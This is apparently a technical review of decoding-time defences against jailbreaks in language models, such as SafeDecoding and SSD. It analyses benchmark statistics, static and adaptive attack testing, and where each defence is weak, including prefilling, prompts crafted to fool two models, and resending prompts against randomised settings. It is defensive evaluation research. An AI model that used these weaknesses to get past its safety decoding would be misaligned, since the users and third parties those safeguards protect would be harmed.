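The SSD paper's ablation table gives a success rate of 4.50% for the default setting on Llama-2-7B-Chat at 20 tokens, but its main results give 5.76%. The 4.50% is probably a copying error. It and the harmful score of 1.28 exactly match the retrained model's results, and no whole number of answers out of 330 gives 4.50%. The 5.76% also fits the neighbouring rows, where the success rate for the union scheme falls as α rises, from 6.36% at 0.6 to 5.76% at 0.8, 5.45% at 1.5 and 5.15% at 2.

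Raising α for the intersection scheme had the opposite effect, even though a higher α gives the safer model more influence. At an α of 0.6, the rate was 8.18%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined distribution then agrees with the draft more often, which raises the match ratio and keeps the system out of the union scheme. A builder therefore has to tune the threshold and α together.

### Judging each token

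Another way to cover the whole answer is to score the candidates at every step with a classifier. Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Root Defense Strategies*, do this without a second language model. They train a small linear classifier on the original model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its predictions, for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. During decoding, the method appends each of the top k candidates to the answer in turn and scores the resulting state:

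$$c(x) = W V^{\top}(h_x - u) + b$$

Here $h_x$ is the hidden state after candidate $x$, $u$ is the average state over the training requests, $V$ reduces the vector to a few main directions, and $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights. A small prediction module estimates $h_x$, so the large model does not have to run a full pass for each candidate.

The method picks the candidate with the highest score, even though the classifier was trained to give harmful requests high scores. In a pilot study, Zeng and colleagues found that a model's hidden states stayed on the harmful side when it refused a harmful request and drifted towards the harmless side when it complied. The score thus seems to track whether the model still treats the request as harmful, so that picking the highest score favours refusal.

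On HEx-PHI, judging every token cut compliance from 89% to 16% for Vicuna-7B and from 46% to 4% for Vicuna-13B. SafeDecoding cut it to 21% and 6%, and both methods reached 0% on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The small gap is expected for plain harmful requests, because the opening of the response usually determines whether the model complies. The study did not test prefilling attacks, where judging every token should help most.

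In one example, the model does recover in mid-sentence. Asked for the best way to steal a car, it began by repeating the question as a statement and then completed it with "not advisable". Zeng and colleagues, who also saw undefended models refuse and then answer, give such changes of course as the reason to judge every token. They mistakenly list SafeDecoding among the defences that wait for a finished answer, when it acts on the first tokens.

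The classifier can choose only from the original model's top k tokens, so, like an intersection, it cannot select a refusal token if none is on that list. SSD's union avoids this by taking candidates from a second model. The classifier is also worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones when the harmless ones contain alarming words. On XSTest, a set built around such requests, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one) was between 0.65 and 0.89, compared with 0.99 or more on the other test sets.

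Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, adjust the whole answer instead of a window of tokens. Their method starts from the logits of a complete draft and updates all positions together, following the gradient of a reward model. They argue that this lets an answer recover from a harmful start, because later tokens no longer depend on a fixed opening. The method requires a suitable reward model and repeated gradient steps for each answer, which take much more computation than a second set of probabilities.

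### When the model reasons before it answers

Counting tokens from the start of the output assumes that the answer begins there, but a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies. A two-token window would cover the first words of that reasoning, which may be much the same for harmful and harmless requests.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *SHALLOWDEFEND* on where the important tokens are in such an output. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its decision in the last turn of a conversation matched the known nature of the request. The average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen.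 With the same format but no training, the shares were 66.3% and 71.8%.

They then measured the per-token divergence between the trained and untrained models using the same format. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The main effect of safety training was no longer on the first tokens of the output.

Ma and colleagues' other tests also suggest that the decision matters most. Removing the decision line lowered safety on every test set, and against attacks written by people, the model did worse than with no defence. Removing the assessment did less damage and mainly increased over-refusal. When they forced the decision to "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training. Training only the tokens up to the decision also made the replies more robust.

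For a decoding-time defence, this suggests placing the window around the decision rather than at the start of the output. The sample space there could shrink to the permitted labels, so the contrast would only need to compare the probability each model assigns to "refuse". The expert would need training examples in which an assessment leads to a refusal, but SafeDecoding's training pairs contain only requests and refusals. The decision is also an obvious target for attack, because overwriting it made replies safer or less safe. An interface that let users prefill the reasoning would expose it.

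This evidence is indirect, because Ma and colleagues changed the models' weights and replayed static attacks. Their models also follow a prescribed format with a labelled decision, whereas a model that reasons freely may reach its conclusion gradually. A window at the start of the final reply is easy to locate but may come too late. If the model has already reasoned in favour of helping, a forced refusal contradicts that reasoning, and the model may abandon the refusal, as Guanaco did. A developer can look for a better position by running the original model and the expert over recorded reasoning for harmful and harmless requests, and logging where their predictions diverge only on the harmful ones.

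## Measuring robustness against known attacks

The usual first check on these defences is a static test, in which the tester replays fixed attack prompts against the defended model and counts the harmful answers. The resulting percentages may not be comparable across papers, because they depend on the model, the prompts and the rule for what counts as harmful, and a change in any of these can change the result more than the defence does.

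### Running the test

Xu and colleagues ran their test of SafeDecoding in four steps:

1. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on them, separately for each original model. For the template attack, they combined each text with two requests, which gives 154 prompts.
2. They sent the prompts to each model without a defence and then with one, using greedy decoding.
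3. They searched every answer for refusal phrases.
4. GPT-4 rated every answer for harm.

The evaluation also included plain requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, with no attack added, as a control. If an attack succeeds no more often than the plain request, stopping it is little evidence that the defense works against jailbreaks.

### Two measures that disagree

Xu and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by counting an answer as a success if it contains none of 18 refusal phrases. The rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but a harmful answer containing "As an example" counts as a refusal, and an off-topic answer without a listed phrase counts as a success. They added phrases for Vicuna, Dolphin and Guanaco, which suggests that a list made for one model misses some refusals by another.

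The rule also favours SafeDecoding in particular, because the method makes these phrases more likely at the start of the answer, whatever follows them.

The harmful score is meant to catch what the phrases miss, and the two measures can be checked against each other. Let $a$ be the attack success rate, and suppose that every answer with a refusal phrase is harmless and scores 1. The other answers score at most 5, so

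$$\text{average harmful score} \le 1 + 4a$$

A higher average means that some answers counted as refusals contained harmful material. This happened with Guanaco under DeepInception, where SafeDecoding left a success rate of 2% but a harmful score of 2.54. At least 38% of the answers must have scored above 1. The defence reduced the success rate by 98%, but it reduced the harmful score, which had been 4.34 without a defence, by about 54% when measured from the minimum of 1.

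Success rates for undefended models can be wrong too. Templates succeeded against plain Vicuna 40% of the time, but the average harmful score was 3.63. The average could have been at most 2.60 if every answer counted as a refusal had received the lowest score. At least a quarter of all answers therefore contained a refusal phrase and still received a harmful rating, so the attack worked more often than the 40% suggests.

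The opposite error occurred with Llama 2. Against retokenization, a defence that splits the words of the prompt into smaller tokens, DeepInception had a success rate of 40% but an average harmful score of only 1.16. At most 16% of all answers can have scored above 1, so most of those counted as successes were harmless.

Wang and colleagues compared phrase matching with a judging model as ways to detect refusals, using harmless questions from XSTest. For Llama-2-7B-Chat with SafeDecoding, phrase matching classified 65.6% of the responses as refusals, while the judging model classified 28.4% as refusals. Many of the responses that phrase matching counted as refusals evidently answered the question but included a cautious sentence.

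Judging models also make errors, which matter most when attacks rarely succeed. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of refusals would give a perfect defence an attack success rate of 3%, close to several figures in the tables below. With so few flagged answers, a person can read them all. A sample of the unflagged ones also needs reading, since a judge can miss harmful answers.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

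The next table gives the results for Vicuna-7B, with harmful scores in brackets. The last column shows whichever of the six other defences had the lowest attack success rate.

| Attack | No defence | SafeDecoding | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 4% (1.12) | 0% (1.02), perplexity filter |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 0% (1.08) | 4% (1.14), Self-Examination |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 4% (1.22) | 12% (1.60), Self-Examination |
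| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 0% (1.08) | 88% (3.00), Self-Examination |
| SAP30 | 83% (4.18) | 9% (1.34) | 16% (1.44), Self-Examination |
| Templates | 40% (3.63) | 5% (1.44) | 12% (1.44), Self-Examination |

SafeDecoding's results on Vicuna are strong on both harmful score and attack success rate. Its lead is clearest under DeepInception, which the other defences did little to stop. Under the other attacks, its margin over Self-Examination is smaller. Under the template attack, the two defences have equal harmful scores, and SafeDecoding leads only on attack success rate.

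Llama-2-Chat has much less room for improvement. The last column of the next table shows ICD, a defence that places one example of a harmful request being refused before the user's prompt.

| Attack | No defence | SafeDecoding | Self-Reminder | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% (2.48) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) |
| AutoDAN | 2% (1.08) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.06) | 0% (1.00) |
| PAIR | 18% (1.18) | 4% (1.14) | 14% (1.14) | 0% (1.02) |
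| DeepInception | 10% (1.18) | 0% (1.00) | 4% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) |
| SAP30 | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) |
| Templates | 0% (1.06) | 0% (1.02) | 0% (1.02) | 0% (1.05) |

GCG was the only attack here that got the undefended model to produce much harmful content, and three defences stopped it completely. Under PAIR, SafeDecoding cut the success rate from 18% to 4%, but the harmful score barely moved. Most of the answers that changed were probably already harmless and only gained a refusal phrase.

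On Llama 2, attacks succeeded no more often against ICD than against SafeDecoding in any test, and ICD needed no second model or training. However, ICD also made Llama 2 a much worse assistant. On Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 70% of the time against ICD, and DeepInception 100%. One example of a refusal in the prompt seems to be enough only for a model that already refuses readily.

### Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin

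Xu and colleagues tested three more models without the competing defences. Each cell gives the result before and after SafeDecoding.

| Prompts | Guanaco | Falcon | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, no attack | 28% (2.06) → 2% (1.22) | 80% (3.64) → 18% (1.32) | 90% (3.44) → 66% (1.84) |
| HEx-PHI, no attack | 37% (2.26) → 1% (1.22) | 55% (2.75) → 16% (1.44) | 89% (3.45) → 51% (2.78) |
| GCG | 98% (4.36) → 18% (1.86) | 90% (3.50) → 8% (1.04) | 96% (3.68) → 24% (2.24) |
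| AutoDAN | 98% (4.68) → 10% (1.58) | 82% (3.88) → 0% (1.06) | 98% (4.32) → 40% (2.58) |
| PAIR | 72% (3.64) → 6% (1.42) | 72% (3.10) → 12% (1.50) | 82% (2.98) → 64% (2.34) |
| DeepInception | 100% (4.34) → 2% (2.54) | 96% (3.30) → 0% (1.18) | 100% (3.04) → 100% (3.60) |
| SAP30 | 80% (3.59) → 16% (1.88) | 88% (3.97) → 7% (1.22) | 89% (4.17) → 65% (3.40) |
| Templates | 59% (3.34) → 4% (1.82) | 62% (2.46) → 8% (1.21) | 89% (4.08) → 44% (3.08) |

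Falcon's results resemble Vicuna's. With the defence, Guanaco's harmful score exceeds the cap of $1 + 4a$ in all eight rows, so the success rates understate the remaining harm.

SafeDecoding is weakest on Dolphin, an uncensored model. Xu and colleagues conclude that it substantially reduces both the attack success rate and the harmful score even there, but under DeepInception the success rate stayed at 100% and the harmful score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Dolphin also still answered two thirds of the plain AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase.

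This is probably because Dolphin ranks refusals too low to enter the sample space, especially inside a story. SafeDecoding then only reorders the compliant openings, which could make an answer more or less harmful. The averages alone cannot show whether the increase under DeepInception is more than chance.

Some of Dolphin's better results are doubtful too. The paper marks the defended results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as coming from prompts made for Llama 2, but not the undefended results. If the marks are right, the two sets of results come from different prompts. The control supports this suspicion, because with SafeDecoding, GCG succeeded on only 24% of AdvBench requests while asking outright succeeded on 66%, so those GCG prompts were hardly working as attacks on Dolphin. The paper also marks Falcon's undefended GCG result this way.

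### What 0 out of 50 shows

A success rate of 0% on 50 prompts does not mean that the attack never works. Suppose its true success rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent. The chance of seeing no success at all is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

An attack with a true success rate of almost 6% would produce no successes in 50 prompts one time in 20. An attacker who could try 20 different prompts at that rate would have a 70% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If two of the 50 prompts succeed, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 12%. To claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs 299 prompts without a single success.

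The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so it does not cover attacks that the tester left out. It is optimistic even for the prompts it covers, because all the DeepInception prompts share one template and 50 of them provide less evidence than 50 unrelated prompts would.

Comparisons between defences need care for the same reason. When two defences face the same prompts, only the prompts on which their results differ show which is better. If the defences were equally good, each of these prompts would be equally likely to favour either one. Five such prompts would all favour the same defence 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. On 50 prompts, a gap of fewer than six answers, or 12 percentage points, is therefore not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

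By this standard, the results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR do not individually establish SafeDecoding's lead over Self-Examination on Vicuna, because the gaps are four, two and four answers. Across all three attacks, SafeDecoding fails four times and Self-Examination fails 14 times. This favours SafeDecoding, although the attacks reuse the same 50 requests. Under DeepInception, the 88-point gap clearly establishes SafeDecoding's lead.

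### A rerun with another judge

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test while evaluating SSD, the method that uses a small expert with recovery training. They used the same 50 requests for GCG and PAIR and the same DeepInception template, but generated their own GCG and PAIR prompts and used Qwen-max as the judge. These are their results on Vicuna:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
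| None | 86% (4.86) | 80% (4.72) | 58% (4.34) |
| SafeDecoding | 0% (1.14) | 4% (1.28) | 0% (1.08) |
| SSD | 10% (1.40) | 18% (2.14) | 8% (2.30) |
| Recovery training of Vicuna itself | 0% (1.00) | 2% (1.08) | 0% (1.02) |
| Self-Examination | 6% (1.48) | 8% (1.66) | 48% (4.04) |

SafeDecoding did as well in Wang and colleagues' tests as in the original paper. The result is more convincing because they were presenting a rival method, which did worse. It also resolves the concern about refusal phrases, at least for Vicuna, because a judging model that rates the answers' content detected almost no harm in them.

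Wang and colleagues do not state which score counts as a success, but it can only have been a 5. Under DeepInception, 58% of the undefended answers were successes and the average score was 4.34. If a 4 had also counted, the other 42% would have scored at most 3, and the average could not have exceeded 4.16.

This strict rule makes SSD look safer than it was. SSD's 8% under DeepInception comes with an average score of 2.30, so at least about a third of its answers scored between 2 and 4. SafeDecoding averaged 1.08, so few of its answers can have been partial failures of this kind. Testers should publish the share of answers at each score so that readers don't have to work it out from averages.

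The Llama 2 results are less informative. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GCG's success rate fell from 20% to 0% with SafeDecoding and to 6% with SSD, while PAIR's stayed at 4% with both. On the 13-billion-parameter model, no attack exceeded 4% even without a defence. Wang and colleagues had limited computing power, so they ran a reduced GCG search on that model, which may have weakened the attack.

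### Contrastive decoding on newer models

All of these models date from 2023. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two contrastive methods, ROSE and Self-CD, on models from 2024. ROSE subtracts the predictions made under a harmful prompt. Self-CD contrasts predictions made with and without an emphasis on safety, mainly to reduce over-refusal. The table also includes AdaSteer and the study's new method, TERM, both of which change the model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. The figures are average success rates over seven attacks, converted from the defence success rates in the paper, with GPT-4o as the judge.

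| Original model | No defence | Self-CD | ROSE | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 45.0% | 20.1% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 62.4% | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 68.4% | 49.1% | 14.1% | 10.7% |

ROSE helped a great deal on Llama but hardly at all on Qwen. The difference was largest under ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites the request and hides it in a nested scenario. With ROSE, the attack's success rate fell from 63% to 15% on Llama and from 73% to 13% on Gemma, but rose from 97% to 100% on Qwen. Since the judge and the attack families were the same, the difference most likely comes from the original model. Qwen may have had almost no preference for refusal that ROSE could amplify, as in the ACD tests without a safety prompt.

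The two activation-based methods were far more consistent, although Dang and colleagues ran every baseline themselves and had more reason to tune their own method than the others. Given their results, anyone choosing ROSE because it needs no training should still test it first on the model they plan to use.

Older attacks rarely succeed against some newer models, even without an added defence. Dang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 5.4% on undefended Qwen3.5-9B. AIM, AutoDAN and GCG never succeeded, while ReNeLLM succeeded 31% of the time. A static test on such a model needs attacks that still work on it, or every defence will appear to succeed.

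There is less evidence on SafeDecoding itself. Dang and colleagues cite it but did not run it, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their test on Llama 3.1. The SafeAligner study ran it on models from 2024, and on Qwen1.5 it was no better than no defence against AutoDAN. The good results on Vicuna therefore do not carry over to every model.

### The same attack name, different results

Two 2026 studies, the TERM study and *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama-3.1-8B without a defence on attacks with the same names, and both used GPT-4o as the judge. *TrajGuard* also evaluated a defence that monitors the model's hidden states while it generates text.

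| Attack | Success rate in the TERM study | Success rate in the TrajGuard study |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 43% | 47% |
| Jailbroken | 39% | 38% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% | 69% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 83% |
| GCG | 40% | 96% |
| Multilingual | 78% | 21% |
| Cipher | 100% | 20% |

The two papers' results agree closely in the first three rows but not at all in the last three. Part of the gap could come from the scoring rules. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer gets the top harm score of 5, while Dang and colleagues ask whether the answer blocked the harmful goal. A garbled reply to an encoded request (the cipher attack) or a request in another language could count as a success under the second rule but not the first.

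The counting rules cannot explain the GCG results, because the stricter count gives the higher rate. The prompts, the underlying requests or the model's settings must have differed. GCG is a search procedure, and its strength depends on how long the search runs and which model it targets.

Llama-2-7B-Chat shows the same spread. GCG succeeded against the undefended model 32% of the time in Xu and colleagues' test, 20% in Wang and colleagues' and 96% in Liu and colleagues' TrajGuard study. The first two tests produced nearly equal harmful scores, 2.48 and 2.40, so the gap between their success rates probably comes from the scoring rule. But if 96% of the answers in the TrajGuard study scored 5, their average was at least 4.84, so they were far more harmful than the answers in the other two tests. The choice of requests may contribute to this difference, since Liu and colleagues used HarmBench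 instead of AdvBench. The system prompt may also matter, since Xu and colleagues gave Llama 2 a long set of safety instructions and note that system prompts can strongly affect both attacks and defences.

An attack can lose almost all its effect when old prompts are reused on a new model. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent published GCG prompts to Qwen2.5-72B with no defence, and 7% succeeded, compared with 5% of plain harmful requests. Reducing that 7% to zero would therefore provide very little evidence that a defence works against GCG.

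An average over several attacks can hide a defence's weakness against one of them. In the DoubtProbe study, the average attack success rate over nine prompt sets was 23.7% without a defence. One set, produced by random search, had a success rate of 83% and accounted for more than a third of that average. RAIN, a decoding-time method in which the model evaluates its own draft and rewinds when necessary, reduced the success rate on that set to 0% and the average to 8.3%. But it barely affected a collection of role-play prompts, where the rate fell from 42.8% to 39.7%. Another defence, SmoothLLM, had the lowest average, at 0.4%, but it also refused 96% of harmless requests.

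To find out why two results differ, a tester has to change one thing at a time. The judge is the easiest to isolate, because a tester who keeps the raw answers can rescore them under a new rule without rerunning the model. Separating the effect of the prompts from that of the model takes more work, because it requires running new attack searches on each model and reporting the undefended rate and the plain-request rate beside every defended rate.

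## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A static test uses prompts that take no account of the defence. An adaptive test measures how often someone who knows how the defence works can find prompts that get past it. The definition comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the developers have fully specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model, the statement of what an attacker can see and do. If the developers then change the defence, they need to test it with a new attack, because otherwise they may only have fitted it to the attacks they already had.

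No test of this kind can prove that a defence is secure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should try as hard as they can to break a defence. The less effort they make, the weaker a low attack success rate is as evidence of security.

### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which correspond to different ways of offering a model.

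| Access | What the attacker observes | Typical deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Parameters, internal states and gradients | A model that anyone can download |
| Output probabilities | The answer and scores for candidate tokens | A programming interface that returns token probabilities |
| Text only | The finished answer | A chat website or app |

A decoding-time defence does nothing against an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can decode without it. SafeDecoding can therefore protect a model only when someone other than the attacker runs it. Researchers have also found that attackers can use a contrast between aligned and base models for harmful purposes.

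Testing with full access is still useful because many hosted services run open models. An attacker can study the original model on their own computer and send only the finished prompts to the service. The expert model may be private, but Xu and colleagues published the method for training it, so a tester should assume the attacker can build something similar. Giving the tester both models covers this case.

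The builder must decide which output probabilities, if any, to return for the two protected tokens. The original model's probabilities show an attacker how strongly a prompt has affected that model, and the corrected ones show how close the defence is to failing. Withholding both would inconvenience few ordinary users, but it probably slows attackers more than it stops them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that attackers often have indirect ways to approximate a model's loss, the number that many attack searches try to reduce.

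At all three levels, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. They also assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the design. That knowledge is realistic for SafeDecoding, since its formula and default settings are public. The threat model should also state what the attacker controls, including whether they can prefill the answer, change the sampling settings or resend a prompt.

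### Which model the SafeDecoding attacks targeted

Xu and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat SafeDecoding. They write that they generated the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts "for each model", which doesn't make clear whether the searches ran against the original model or the defended one.

Xu and colleagues' results for the perplexity filter suggest that they generated the attack prompts against the original model and reused them. On Vicuna, AutoDAN had a success rate of 88% and a harmful score of 4.92 both with and without the filter. PAIR's scores were also the same in both cases, at 88% and 4.66. Reusing prompts would produce this pattern, because under greedy decoding a prompt that passes the filter gets the same answer as before. New searches against the filtered model would probably have produced different prompts and at least slightly different scores. The filter also stopped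 every GCG prompt, as expected if the prompts weren't adapted to it. Nothing in the paper suggests that Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding differently.

The attack prompts used to test SafeDecoding are also public. The dataset's page, Hugging Face's *SafeDecoding Attackers*, lists prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception and gives the size as under 1,000 rows, but does not name the system that the searches targeted. With 50 requests and five models, one set of prompts per model would come to at most 750 for the three search attacks. Separate searches against the undefended model and each of the seven defences would have produced 2,400 prompts for Vicuna and Llama 2 alone. If the dataset is complete and each row holds one prompt, most of the defences must have been tested on the same prompts. The row count doesn't rule out a second set made only for SafeDecoding. The code that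 ran the searches should show which system they targeted, since it has to call the model under attack.

SafeDecoding's low attack success rates were probably measured against an attacker who did not know that the defence existed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work may lead others to develop attacks that bypass the defence.

### Tests of other contrastive defences

Two other studies also report no attack designed to defeat the defence in their main texts. Zhao and colleagues tested ACD, which contrasts two optimised prompts, against two existing jailbreak prompts on one model. Wang and colleagues tested SSD against GCG, PAIR, DeepInception and prefilling, and state that they developed it using only publicly available jailbreak prompts.

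Prefilling comes closest to an adaptive test of SafeDecoding, although its inventors did not design it as one. The attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, which is the part SafeDecoding protects, and in Wang and colleagues' tests SafeDecoding made practically no difference to the attack. SafeDecoding clearly fails against an attacker who can do this, but the result does not show how it performs when the attacker controls only the prompt.

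Liu and colleagues tested Alignment-Enhanced Decoding on five models with four jailbreak attacks. Their defence depends on an index that should rise during an attack, so an adaptive test would have to check whether an attack can succeed while the index stays low. They did not investigate why the index varies so much between jailbreak prompts, reaching 100 times the threshold for some. Without an explanation, developers can't predict how reliable the index would be against new attacks. The same uncertainty applies to SSD, because it switches to its safer scheme only when two models disagree.

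Comparisons by other groups have also used existing attacks. *SafeInfer* (2024), which presents another decoding-time defence, tests SafeDecoding and Self-CD as baselines against popular jailbreak methods on Llama 2. Stanford AIMS's *AdvPrompter* contains judgements from the AISafetyLab evaluation toolkit on 50 attack prompts written by a trained language model. Vicuna-7B received the same 50 prompts with and without SafeDecoding, so this was also a replay of existing prompts.

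### Twelve defences that failed

Research on other kinds of defence gives some idea of how reliable results from static attacks are. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. They used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers, depending on which they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

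Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
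| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | every case tested |
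| MELON | Compares two runs, one with a hidden task | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than static ones. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark and 96% of the time under an adaptive search. Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. For the three prompt-based defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it.

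The study shows that a near-zero success rate for static attacks is weak evidence of robustness. But none of the 12 defences changes how the model chooses its next token, so the results don't establish that contrastive decoding would fail in the same way.

Two of the failures are more directly relevant because the defences involved resemble parts of a contrastive defence. RPO optimises a prompt to prevent harmful answers, as ACD does for the safe side of its contrast. Circuit Breakers changes a model's weights to resist attacks, and SafeDecoding's expert also depends on extra training. The resemblance is only partial, because ACD and SafeDecoding amplify a difference between two distributions, while RPO and Circuit Breakers rely on a single one.

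More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected subset of cases, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. The human figure pools many people's attempts, so it doesn't describe a typical attacker. It is still the relevant figure for a public service, because one person can find a working prompt and share it.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

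Shi and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind tests Gemini against indirect prompt injection. They found that many defences did well on a static set of attacks but failed after small changes to those attacks. A static set can also become outdated as the model changes, so Google DeepMind continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

They also warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. A model that follows instructions poorly may also fail to follow an attacker's, and they found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. This matters for SSD and AlignBeam, which use small models as the safer model in the contrast. A small expert may resist an attack because it does not understand the prompt, and replacing it with a more capable model could remove that protection.

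In tests by Shi and colleagues, the attacker optimises against one set of invented user conversations, and the testers count successes on conversations that the attacker has not seen. This favours attacks that work in many situations, which Shi and colleagues consider the most worrying because an attacker can build one with few resources and use it against many people. A tester of jailbreak defences could likewise hold back some harmful requests to see whether an attack exploits a general weakness or works for only one request.

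Shi and colleagues recommend protecting a system at several layers because nobody can list every possible attack. They regard most defences as ways to make attacks harder and more expensive. By that standard, SafeDecoding could be worth using even if an adaptive attack eventually broke it, provided the tester reports how much effort the attack took.

### Fooling two models at once

SafeDecoding's formula suggests what an adaptive attack would have to achieve. At the default α of 3, a compliant opening beats a refusal only if the expert's preference for compliance is at least two thirds as strong as the original model's. An adaptive attacker would therefore look for prompts that work on both models. Replaying prompts found by a search against the original model alone tests whether they happen to work on the expert too.

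How hard this is depends on how closely the two models' failures are related. There is reason to expect related failures, because the expert is a lightly modified copy of the original, trained only on harmful requests with no jailbreak text around them. Any resistance it has to jailbreaks must therefore come from generalising beyond those examples, and an adaptive attacker searches for cases where that generalisation fails.

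The expert's own results are a reason to expect the opposite. When run alone, the Vicuna expert resisted most of the attacks that broke the original model. Light training can evidently make a large difference to how a model responds to an attack, at least when the attacker hasn't targeted the trained copy.

The published success rates cannot show how strongly the failures are related. Under PAIR, the original model failed on 44 of 50 prompts and the expert on nine. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on about eight prompts:

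$$50 \times \frac{44}{50} \times \frac{9}{50} \approx 7.9$$

If the expert failed only where the original model did, the number would be nine. The two possibilities differ by about one prompt because the original model resisted so few. Under GCG it resisted none, so its failures don't vary and can't be correlated with anything.

A builder can get better evidence by logging probabilities than by counting failures. For a varied set of existing attack prompts, the builder records how much more likely each model's first token is to begin a compliant answer than a refusal. If this measure rises and falls together in the expert and the original model, the two models share weaknesses and the contrast adds less protection than it seems to. If the measurements are unrelated, an attacker has a harder task. The log covers only existing prompts, so it can guide the design but can't replace an adaptive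 test.

An expert from a different model family might share fewer weaknesses with the original, but there is little evidence for this. GCG prompts made for Llama 2 usually succeeded against undefended Falcon, but so did most plain harmful requests. AlignBeam uses a model from another family but barely increased refusals on jailbreak prompts.

Testing should cover more than the comparison between the two models. The defence also needs a refusal to be among the candidate tokens, and it needs the original model to keep refusing after it takes over at the third token. Xu and colleagues' 31 answers that began with a refusal and then complied came from attacks that did not target this handover, so an attack designed to exploit it might produce more.

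### Randomising α and m

Xu and colleagues propose countering new attacks by choosing α and the protected window m at random, so that the attacker would not know the exact settings for a given answer. They describe this as future work and report no test of it, but some predictions can be made from their formula.

Suppose a prompt makes the original model give "Sure" a probability 80 percentage points higher than a refusal, and the expert model 57 points higher. "Sure" then ranks above the refusal during decoding if its lead in the expert model is above the threshold in the table.

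| α | Expert's lead needed for compliance | Outcome with a lead of 57 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 points | complies |
| 4 | 60 points | refuses |
| 5 | 64 points | refuses |

A service that drew α at random from these three values would comply one time in three, so an attacker who sent the same prompt five times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one compliant opening. A service with α fixed at 5 would refuse every time. More generally, when the original model gives the compliant opening a higher probability than the refusal, a higher α makes refusal more likely, so always using the highest value in the range is at least as safe as drawing from the range.

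Some attacks would succeed at any α, so randomising it cannot stop them. If the expert gives compliance the same probability advantage over refusal as the original model does, the formula preserves that advantage whatever the value of α.

The effect of a random m is harder to predict, because a longer window changes the text from which the original model continues. It might catch some answers that turn harmful after a refusal. But Xu and colleagues found that a window of one token protected less well than a window of two, so the range should start at two or higher. An attacker who can resend prompts would also sometimes get the shortest window in the range.

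Randomness could still make a working prompt harder to find, because the same prompt would succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The results for MELON suggest that uncertainty about a defence has some value, since an attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the design and 95% when they did. However, an attacker can average over repeated attempts, and *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that only making each attempt less reliable is a poor defence against someone who needs just one success.

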